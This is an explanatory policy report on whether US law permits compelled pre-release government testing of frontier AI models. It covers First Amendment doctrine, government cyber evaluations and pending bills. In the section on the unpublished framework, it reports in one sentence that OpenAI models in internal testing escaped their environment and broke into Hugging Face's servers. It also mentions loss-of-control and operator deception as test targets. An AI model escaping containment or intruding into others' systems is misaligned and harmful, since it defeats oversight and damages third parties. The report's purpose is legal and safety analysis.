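# Legal limits on compelled pre-release government testing of AI models

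## What a testing mandate asks of a developer, and how courts review it

Pre-release testing means testing a finished or nearly finished AI model before its developer offers it to the public. Government bodies in the United States have so far done this only with the developer's agreement. A testing mandate would replace that agreement with a legal duty. How far American law allows that is mostly a question about the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The answer varies with what a mandate demands, and mandates can demand quite different things.

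The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model may lose that status within months. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its output for a given input, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. Training, which sets their values, takes a great deal of computing and money. Once training ends, the weights are a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

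That is why the manner of release matters. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model through a chat window or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Customers never get the weights, and if something goes wrong, the developer can block a user, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A government test that finds a danger a week after release may still do some good if the model is a paid service, but it mostly can't if the weights are already online. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) accordingly treats training, the release of weights and API access as separate points at which a law could require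 official approval.

### Five demands that a law can make separately

Tamarack, a hypothetical company, has finished a model and plans to launch it as a paid service on March 1. Congress wants to know whether the model could help someone break into a power grid.

Congress might require Tamarack to let officials use the model, perhaps with its safeguards off, or in the extreme case to hand over a copy of the weights. Handing something over for inspection may not be speech at all. Tamarack's better objection may rest on the Constitution's limits on government searches and on the taking of private property, which can include trade secrets.

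Congress might also require Tamarack to disclose what data went into the model, what its own tests found, and how dangerous it thinks the model is. Tamarack would rather not make these statements, so the legal question is when the government may compel speech. The answer depends partly on whether officials want a fact or an opinion.

A duty to wait, unlike the other two duties, delays the launch. If the model or its output counts as speech, a rule that keeps Tamarack from launching until the test is over begins to look like a prior restraint, which is a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

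Suppose next that the officials finish testing and tell Tamarack to retrain the model so that it refuses certain questions about software flaws. A duty to obey would give the government some control over the model's output, which is a different intrusion from delay. A law could impose only the delay, letting Tamarack launch the model unchanged after waiting thirty days and reading the officials' advice.

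The last step is publishing the results. The First Amendment generally allows the agency to post its findings in its own words, though Tamarack might still object if they reveal its secrets. If the law requires Tamarack to post the agency's verdict on the company's website, it is again forcing Tamarack to speak.

A legislature can impose these demands separately or together. A law requiring only access would let Tamarack launch on March 1 while officials were still running their tests, and one requiring only reporting would give officials no access to the model. Real proposals tend to include several demands. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, combines four, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a covered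 model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would wait 30 days, or 60 if the agency extended the review. They could then generally deploy the model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations, although they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

### What the First Amendment protects, and against whom

The First Amendment says that Congress shall make no law "abridging the freedom of speech." Courts have developed many rules from those words, some of which would surprise a newcomer.

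The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech generally constrains only government, from Congress to town councils, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress. Tamarack therefore has no First Amendment complaint against a bank that refuses to buy its service until a private laboratory has tested the model, but it may have one against a federal agency that makes the same demand with the force of law.

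The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In the classic case, from 1943, the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. Companies can also object to compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that when government compels a company to publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech.

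Listeners have rights too. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on indecent material online because, as *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) recounts, the ban suppressed speech "that adults have a constitutional right to receive." So if a model's output is speech, delaying Tamarack's launch burdens the people waiting to use the model as well as the company.

These protections apply only to speech, so a law that mainly restricts conduct with no expressive element may get no First Amendment review. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1986 case in which officials enforced a public health law against premises that contained a bookstore. The owners invoked the First Amendment and lost because the law regulated how the building was used. It is disputed whether a law regulating AI models restricts speech or only non-expressive conduct.

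### Content, and the three levels of review

Once a court decides that a law burdens protected speech, it usually asks whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its topic, message or viewpoint. A content-neutral law applies regardless of these.

Two sign laws show the difference between content-based and content-neutral rules. Gilbert, a town in Arizona, sorted outdoor signs by the kind of information on them and set different limits for each kind. It treated political signs more generously than signs giving directions to an event, and its limits restricted how a pastor could advertise services that his church held in rented rooms around town. An official had to read a sign's message to know which rule applied, so the code was content-based. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* contrasts Gilbert's code with a law that singled out signs by their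 location, whatever their subject, and was neutral on its face.

A rule that every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing must wait thirty days applies regardless of topic, while a rule that models must not explain how to break into a computer plainly targets one. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that compelled speech is usually treated as content-based, since a law that makes someone say a particular thing dictates the content.

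Courts then use the classification to choose a level of review, which sets how strong the government's reason must be and how closely the law must fit it.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, presuming them unconstitutional and upholding them only if they are the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Laws seldom survive this test. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, the Supreme Court used it to strike down the town's sign code. The town said that it wanted tidy streets and safe traffic, but it restricted signs for church services while allowing large political signs, which clutter streets and distract drivers just as much. The Supreme Court has accepted national security as a compelling interest, at least in some contexts, so in a case about AI and cyberattacks, much of the dispute would probably be over whether the law was the least restrictive means of protecting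 that interest.

Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for content-neutral laws. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The standard example is New York City's control of the volume at a Central Park bandshell, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1989. The city wanted to protect neighbors from noise, its rule applied regardless of what the bands played, and it did not have to prove that no less restrictive rule would have worked. Courts review regulation of advertising and other commercial speech more leniently than regulation of most speech, under the *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer* tests.

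Rational-basis review is the minimum any law must meet. A law passes if a court can conceive of any reasonable set of facts that justifies it. Courts apply this test to laws that restrict only unprotected speech and to ordinary business regulation. In the 1960s, New York convicted a man named Ginsberg of selling a pornographic magazine to a 16-year-old. The conviction stood because minors have no First Amendment right to buy such material, so the state only had to show that its lawmakers could rationally think it harmful.

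The burden of proof depends on the standard of review. The government has to prove almost nothing under rational basis review, but under intermediate or strict scrutiny it has to prove its case, and a danger it can only conjecture may not be enough.

### How often the choice of test decides the case

The standard of review very often decides the outcome, as it did in litigation over a Texas law on pornography sites. In 2023 Texas required commercial websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's material was sexually explicit and harmful to minors. A trade association sued. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, reasoning that the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court held that both had used the wrong test. It applied intermediate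 scrutiny, under which the state need not choose the least restrictive means, and upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, in a dissent quoted in Howe (2025), *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

The same thing can happen within a single statute. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a California law that requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026), the court treated reports on a company's own emissions and on the energy it buys as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and left that requirement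 in force. It applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, because those reports concern other people's conduct, and found it likely unconstitutional. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether that requirement could be removed without invalidating the rest of the law. A court could similarly strike down a mandate's requirement that Tamarack report while upholding its requirement that Tamarack give access.

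A small change in what a developer must report can change which test a court applies. In *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, a guide for lawmakers, Branum (2025) expects only rational-basis review if an AI developer must file documents showing that its data centers meet a renewable-energy rule. Branum expects heightened and possibly strict scrutiny if the developer must disclose how it trains its model to avoid hate speech or political misinformation, because that disclosure is tied to editorial choices.

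Still, the test doesn't always decide the outcome. The textbook chapter *Contemporary Speech Doctrine and the Principle of Content Discrimination* points out that Gilbert's sign code was so poorly designed that all nine justices thought it would have failed intermediate scrutiny as well.

### No ruling on compelled testing so far

As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on a law compelling pre-release testing of an AI model. Bills are pending in Congress, but none has become law, and President Trump's June executive order on model testing is expressly voluntary.

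The nearest case is *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether any is under copyright and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued to block the law. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it in March, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, and here the listener's interest favored the state. But Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

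xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit judges who heard argument on November 18 seemed skeptical of the company's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Ten days later they had published no decision, by the account of Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Some lawyers fear that a broad ruling for xAI could undo AI transparency laws across the country, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July. Even so, the California law demands published information and nothing else. No official gets to run a model under it, and no developer has to delay a launch while a test goes on.

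## How governments test models for cyber capability before release today

American officials already test frontier models before public release, though no law requires developers to cooperate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of the testing. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the office's core job barely changed. It still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

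In late September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The office now appears on NIST's website under its third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its known agreements with developers all predate this name.

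CAISI relies mainly on those agreements for access to models. As of May, Congress had not given it a permanent legal footing, though some members had drafted bills that would. So CAISI can't order a developer to hand over a model and has to ask for it instead.

### What developers have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to sign testing agreements with NIST. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the announcement to August 2024. Under the agreements, NIST would get access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release," as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not include other frontier developers.

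On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that their developers had still not released. The total seems to include tests of models already on the market, so it probably overstates the number of pre-release tests.

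Tom's Hardware described this group as every major American frontier lab, though it does not include Meta. In June the White House was still publicly urging Meta to submit its models, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

If Tamarack, the company with the March 1 launch, signed a similar agreement, it would deal mainly with CAISI, which the Commerce Secretary has made the industry's main point of contact in the government. Specialists from other agencies might join the testing. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government that CAISI convenes.

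Tamarack would then give the testers access to the model. An API might be enough, without giving them a copy of the weights. But the agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which presumably means running the model on computers cleared for secret work.

The testers would probably get a different version of the model from the one customers use. NIST reports that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model refuses many requests for help with hacking, so a tester who got only refusals would learn about the safeguards but very little about the model's underlying ability. That ability matters because users sometimes find ways around safeguards, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them. Officials would then be testing something more dangerous than what Tamarack plans to sell. The score would measure what the model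 could do if someone got past its safeguards, and a separate test would have to establish how hard that is for an ordinary customer.

Tamarack might also hand over documents, since the agreements support "information-sharing," which could cover a good deal. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the newer federal arrangements may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to make it misbehave.

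NIST announced no fixed period for a test, so the time testers have presumably depends on the developer's launch schedule. It also announced no power to delay a launch. NIST described the agreements as a way to encourage "voluntary product improvements," so if CAISI found that Tamarack's model was very good at breaking into power grids, Tamarack could strengthen its safeguards, delay the launch or release the model anyway. Of the five demands that a law might make, the agreements cover access and some reporting, but as far as NIST has described them, they impose no duty to wait or to obey.

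The public sees little of the test results, and it began to see even less in 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its reviews. CAISI has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. But CAISI did not need permission to test that model, because Z.ai had published the weights.

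### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government, also by agreement. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm in April 2026. The institute has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, so it can compare a new model with its predecessors on the same tasks.

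The institute is British, so the First Amendment doesn't bind it. Its reports still matter to the American debate because they include its test methods and the models' scores, which makes them some of the best public evidence of what a government can learn about a model by testing it.

### Four kinds of cyber test

Cyber tests vary mostly in how much the model has to do for itself. In the simplest, a tester asks the model about network protocols or common programming errors and marks the answers. This costs almost nothing, but a model that knows the textbook material can score very well without being able to break into anything. The British institute began by asking models such questions through a chat window, and moved on to other tests as models improved.

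Capture-the-flag tasks are modeled on competitions among human hackers. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to find the weakness and use it to retrieve the flag. Marking is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. The institute grades its tasks from beginner to expert, and two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete the beginner ones. But even an expert task tests one skill in isolation, and it always has a solution because the testers built the weakness into the system.

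Tests on real software lack that guarantee. The model gets a program that people use and has to find a mistake nobody planted, then perhaps show that an attacker could exploit it. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate abilities, and finding them is as useful to the software's maker as to an attacker. The most valuable finds are zero-days, flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Mythos Preview found thousands of them in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Such tests are hard to grade because there is no answer key, so someone has to check each supposed flaw. They also give the tester a list of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, which is one good reason to keep some results confidential.

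The most demanding test is the cyber range, a simulated network of many machines. A real intrusion takes dozens of steps, and a failure at any of them can end it. On a range, the model has to carry out the steps in sequence without human guidance. Testers can record how far the model got as well as whether it finished, so they still learn something about models that fail.

All of these scores depend on how much computing the tester allows. A model works through a problem by producing tokens, which are fragments of text somewhat shorter than a word, and testers cap the number it may use. With a higher cap, it can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a higher cap.

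### What the tests of Claude Mythos Preview found

The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That figure is an average over five runs, each capped at 50 million tokens.

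The range results attracted more attention. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, each capped at 100 million tokens. No earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving as it approached the token cap, and the institute expects that it would have got further with more tokens.

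A second range, "Cooling Tower," centers on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network parts of the range. The institute warned against concluding that the model can't attack a power plant, since the test gave little evidence of how it would handle the industrial equipment.

The test conditions favored the model. The ranges had no human defenders and lacked much of the defensive software that a well-run company would have, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also told it to attack and given it network access. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone had got it into the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding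 is serious, but considerably narrower than some of the alarm about the model suggests. A court deciding how real the danger from a particular model is would probably consider roughly this kind of evidence.

The institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the new version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. The new version also did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

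With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. Completing "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress, because it shows that the model could complete the industrial range only a month after the first report recorded a failure. This makes a testing mandate harder to design, because a test describes the version and budget the testers had, and a developer may have a more capable version ready before the report is out. Results from an early test may not describe the released product, but testing just before launch leaves less time to fix problems.

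### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The White House also acted in response to Mythos Preview and similar models. Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made pre-release review mandatory. A draft that President Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day window. The order he signed on June 2 makes review voluntary and shortens the window to 30 days. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing.

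The section gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps defend civilian ones. The three must consult others, including NIST, which houses CAISI, but NIST does not share the lead. The order gave the lead agencies 60 days, until August 1, to do two things.

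The US government was to build a classified benchmarking process that tests models for advanced cyber capabilities and sets a threshold for them. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," which leaves them free to share very little.

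There are sensible reasons to keep the tests secret. If they were public, a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile government could learn what the NSA finds most worrying. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is set correctly. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, since they already work for the agencies concerned and take no money from the developers. Testing would take longer with them involved.

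How much this matters depends on the consequences of designation. As long as the review is voluntary, a developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation can decline to take part. If Congress made the same designation trigger a mandatory wait before release, the developer would have to contest it even though both the test and the score are secret.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, the framework should let a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It should also let the developer work with officials to choose "trusted partners," who get the model early to use in strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

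The order's 30-day window runs up to the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," though news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If Tamarack planned to give a few power companies its model on February 1, a month before the public launch, government access would begin on January 2 at the earliest. Officials who kept their access would have had the model for almost two months by March 1. The order sets no minimum period for the partners' head start, and the phrase "up to" allows a review shorter than 30 days. It also doesn't specify what happens if testers find a serious risk near the end of the window.

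Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The framework was supposed to supply the details. These terms matter to developers because a model with its safeguards off is both a trade secret and a possible weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

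The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer that refuses to take part therefore breaks no rule in the order. But the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves agencies with whatever authority they have under other laws, and within two weeks the Commerce Department had used its export control authority to force two Anthropic models off the market.

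Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept Tamarack's model for 50 days, or let its details leak, Tamarack could not sue based on the order alone. It would have to rely on a contract with the government or some other law.

Voluntary testing could fail in three ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of the order. A major developer may decline to take part, the government may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the problem. A compulsory law could address the first, but the other two would be just as likely under a mandate.

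### The framework that nobody published

A White House official announced on August 3 that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Outsiders expected to read the framework, because the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. But the official told Axios that the administration would not broadcast a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

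The next day, White House staff took companies through the document. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Withholding them may work against the purpose of a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing won't opt in to something they know so little about.

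Public accounts of the framework's contents come mostly from unnamed people who attended the briefings, so they deserve some caution. Those people told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies to closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It apparently doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can access it and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

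Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This reduces the risk that a company tests one version and launches another, but a government review shortly before launch would come too late to prevent dangers that arise earlier in development. In July, for example, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

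The framework's exclusion of open models is harder to understand, at least on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so pre-release testing should be most valuable for these models. The framework reportedly even provides that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The gap could matter in a constitutional case, because a government that claims an urgent interest in stopping AI cyberattacks will have to explain why it left out the releases it can't undo. An exemption in a voluntary scheme is weaker evidence than one in a statute, but a challenger would surely bring it up.

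### The lawsuit over the records

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. After receiving no documents, the group sued on September 1 in the federal court in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms of their participation and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

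The group also wants to know what legal authority the agencies rely on. According to the complaint, the agencies had named no statute as the basis for the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's own summary of the case, asserts that no such statute exists. An agency doesn't need much authority to accept help that a company freely offers, so this objection is only as strong as the claim that the framework is voluntary in name only.

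Most of the complaint is about speed. Developers had been releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, and Protect Democracy argues that each release gives officials another chance to apply rules that outsiders cannot see. If the records arrived after a year of litigation, several generations of models would already have gone through the process they describe. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the group therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that takes effect while a case continues, and wanted the records by September 30.

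The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests bearing on national security could contain classified information. That is a fair reason to withhold the tests, which Protect Democracy didn't request. Protecting companies' secrets may be a better reason to withhold records, since the Act exempts confidential commercial information and an agreement between the government and a developer could well contain some. That seems less likely to justify withholding the whole framework.

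The framework's missing text matters under the First Amendment because it would show whether participating companies merely lend officials their models for a month or also promise to delay a launch until officials are satisfied. Such a promise would make release depend on government permission, which would raise the question of how freely the company agreed to it. Protect Democracy wrote in the complaint, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

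## Laws and bills that would make testing compulsory

The federal government has compelled AI developers to report on the safety of their models only once. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct parts of industry for national defense and demand information from companies. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models, mainly those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which people attack a model or try to misuse it to learn what harm it could do. The order specifically mentioned tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws.

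The order gave officials no right to run tests themselves and no power to delay a launch. Critics doubted that a law about wartime production authorized even the order's limited requirements. No court settled the question before President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, soon after he returned to office, according to Boston 25 News' *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

A new statute would remove doubt about the government's authority to require testing, but not about whether the requirement violates the First Amendment. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an office to review models for national security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones, but it expired when that Congress ended. The bills now pending differ on who should do the testing and whether the testers should have any say over release.

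### Access, a wait and conditions on release

The American AI Security Act gives testers more influence than any other pending testing bill with a known sponsor. The bill, from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered foundation models" with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would examine the models developers submit for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

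The bill Gottheimer announced in September would give the NSA 30 days to review a model and let it extend the review only once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. To launch on March 1, Tamarack would have to submit its model by January 30, or by December 31 to allow for an extension.

The duty would apply again whenever Tamarack deployed the model after a "substantial modification." Developers update their models constantly, so if Commerce defined the term broadly, a company could spend much of the year waiting for reviews. A narrow definition could let a developer get a modest model through review and then make it much more dangerous without another review.

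Making release depend on the NSA's recommendations could come close to giving the agency the power to ban a model, since it might recommend something that Tamarack can't do without ruining the product. The exception for missed deadlines protects a developer if the agency never reviews its model, but not if the agency sends recommendations on day 59 that are impossible to follow.

In that situation, Tamarack would want to know whether it could appeal, what penalty it would face for launching in defiance of the NSA, and how the agency would have to protect the model and the company's secrets. The accounts in MeriTalk and New Jersey 101.5 don't mention any of these terms. Commerce's regulations could supply some of them, though Congress would normally have to create a penalty or a right to go to court.

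Gottheimer argues that testing should be compulsory because companies may not keep cooperating. He wrote in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* that responsible companies worked with the government quickly after the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, "but we cannot trust that that will always be the norm." The largest American developers have mostly cooperated so far, so his argument is about companies that come later, or the same companies under more commercial pressure. He also told an audience in November that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

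### Access without a veto

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, introduced on July 21, would also require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Developers would be free to ignore what the agency finds. Access includes the weights and the configuration files and software needed to run them, so the government would apparently get a working copy. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, seem to allow testing through an API.

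The NSA would then share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions." Lawyers at King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), call the result a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. They also point out that release doesn't depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no rule for tests that run past 21 days and no process for resolving disputes over the results. On the most natural reading of the bill, Tamarack could launch on day 22 whatever the testers had found.

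Warner's bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition directly targets dangerous models, but developers would have to know how dangerous a model is before the government has tested it. A new board at NIST, with members from inside and outside government, would develop evaluations to determine which models are covered. Developers could contest having to list a model in a new public registry, but the bill provides no similar procedure for contesting the duty to give access.

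A developer that broke the access rule would owe at least $100,000 a day, but the Attorney General would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. The fine would apply to each day that the model is available without the NSA's guidance, so the total could depend partly on how quickly the NSA issues that guidance.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a heavier penalty, at least $1 million a day, in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would place the testing program in the Energy Department, which oversees the national nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to take part and supply, on request, a system's code, training data and weights. No one could deploy a covered system, or publish its weights, without complying.

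Coverage here depends on computing power, with the same 10^26 threshold as the 2023 order. A developer can tell in advance whether a model will meet that threshold, which it can't easily do with Warner's definition. But better training methods can give models below the threshold dangerous capabilities. The Energy Secretary could change the definition only if Congress approved the change by joint resolution.

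The department would test for more than weapons and cyberattack risks. It would also collect data on the chance of "loss-of-control" incidents, of models deceiving their operators, and of a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." It's hard to see how a laboratory test of a finished model could measure its effect on labor markets.

Afterward, the developer would receive a formal report on the risks. The Secretary would have no express power to reject the model and no deadline for finishing the tests. A developer that had handed over everything could argue that it had complied and was free to launch. The department could answer that taking part includes waiting until the tests are over. If the department is right, the wait has no fixed end, which may be worse for a developer than the 60 days in the American AI Security Act.

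The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The program would also develop options that could include nationalization if superintelligence seemed likely. The sponsors evidently see testing as a way to gather evidence for stronger laws.

### Private auditors and emergency orders

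The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, would not require a government test before release. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and any frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the day it launched. The report would include the results of the risk assessments done under the developer's plan, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, normally within 72 hours.

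The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a private auditor licensed by Commerce. The auditor would get access to the company's systems and unredacted records and would report to the company and to Commerce at least every six months. Commerce could also demand an extra assessment, for example after an incident. The bill would therefore compel access for a private firm that the developer pays, but Tamarack wouldn't need the firm's approval to launch on March 1.

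Under a separate provision of the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single qualifying incident. Qualifying incidents include a model giving help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

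An emergency order would start as a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and would take effect when the developer received it. The developer would get no prior notice if the Secretary thought the danger too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence for the order. A provisional order could last at most 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

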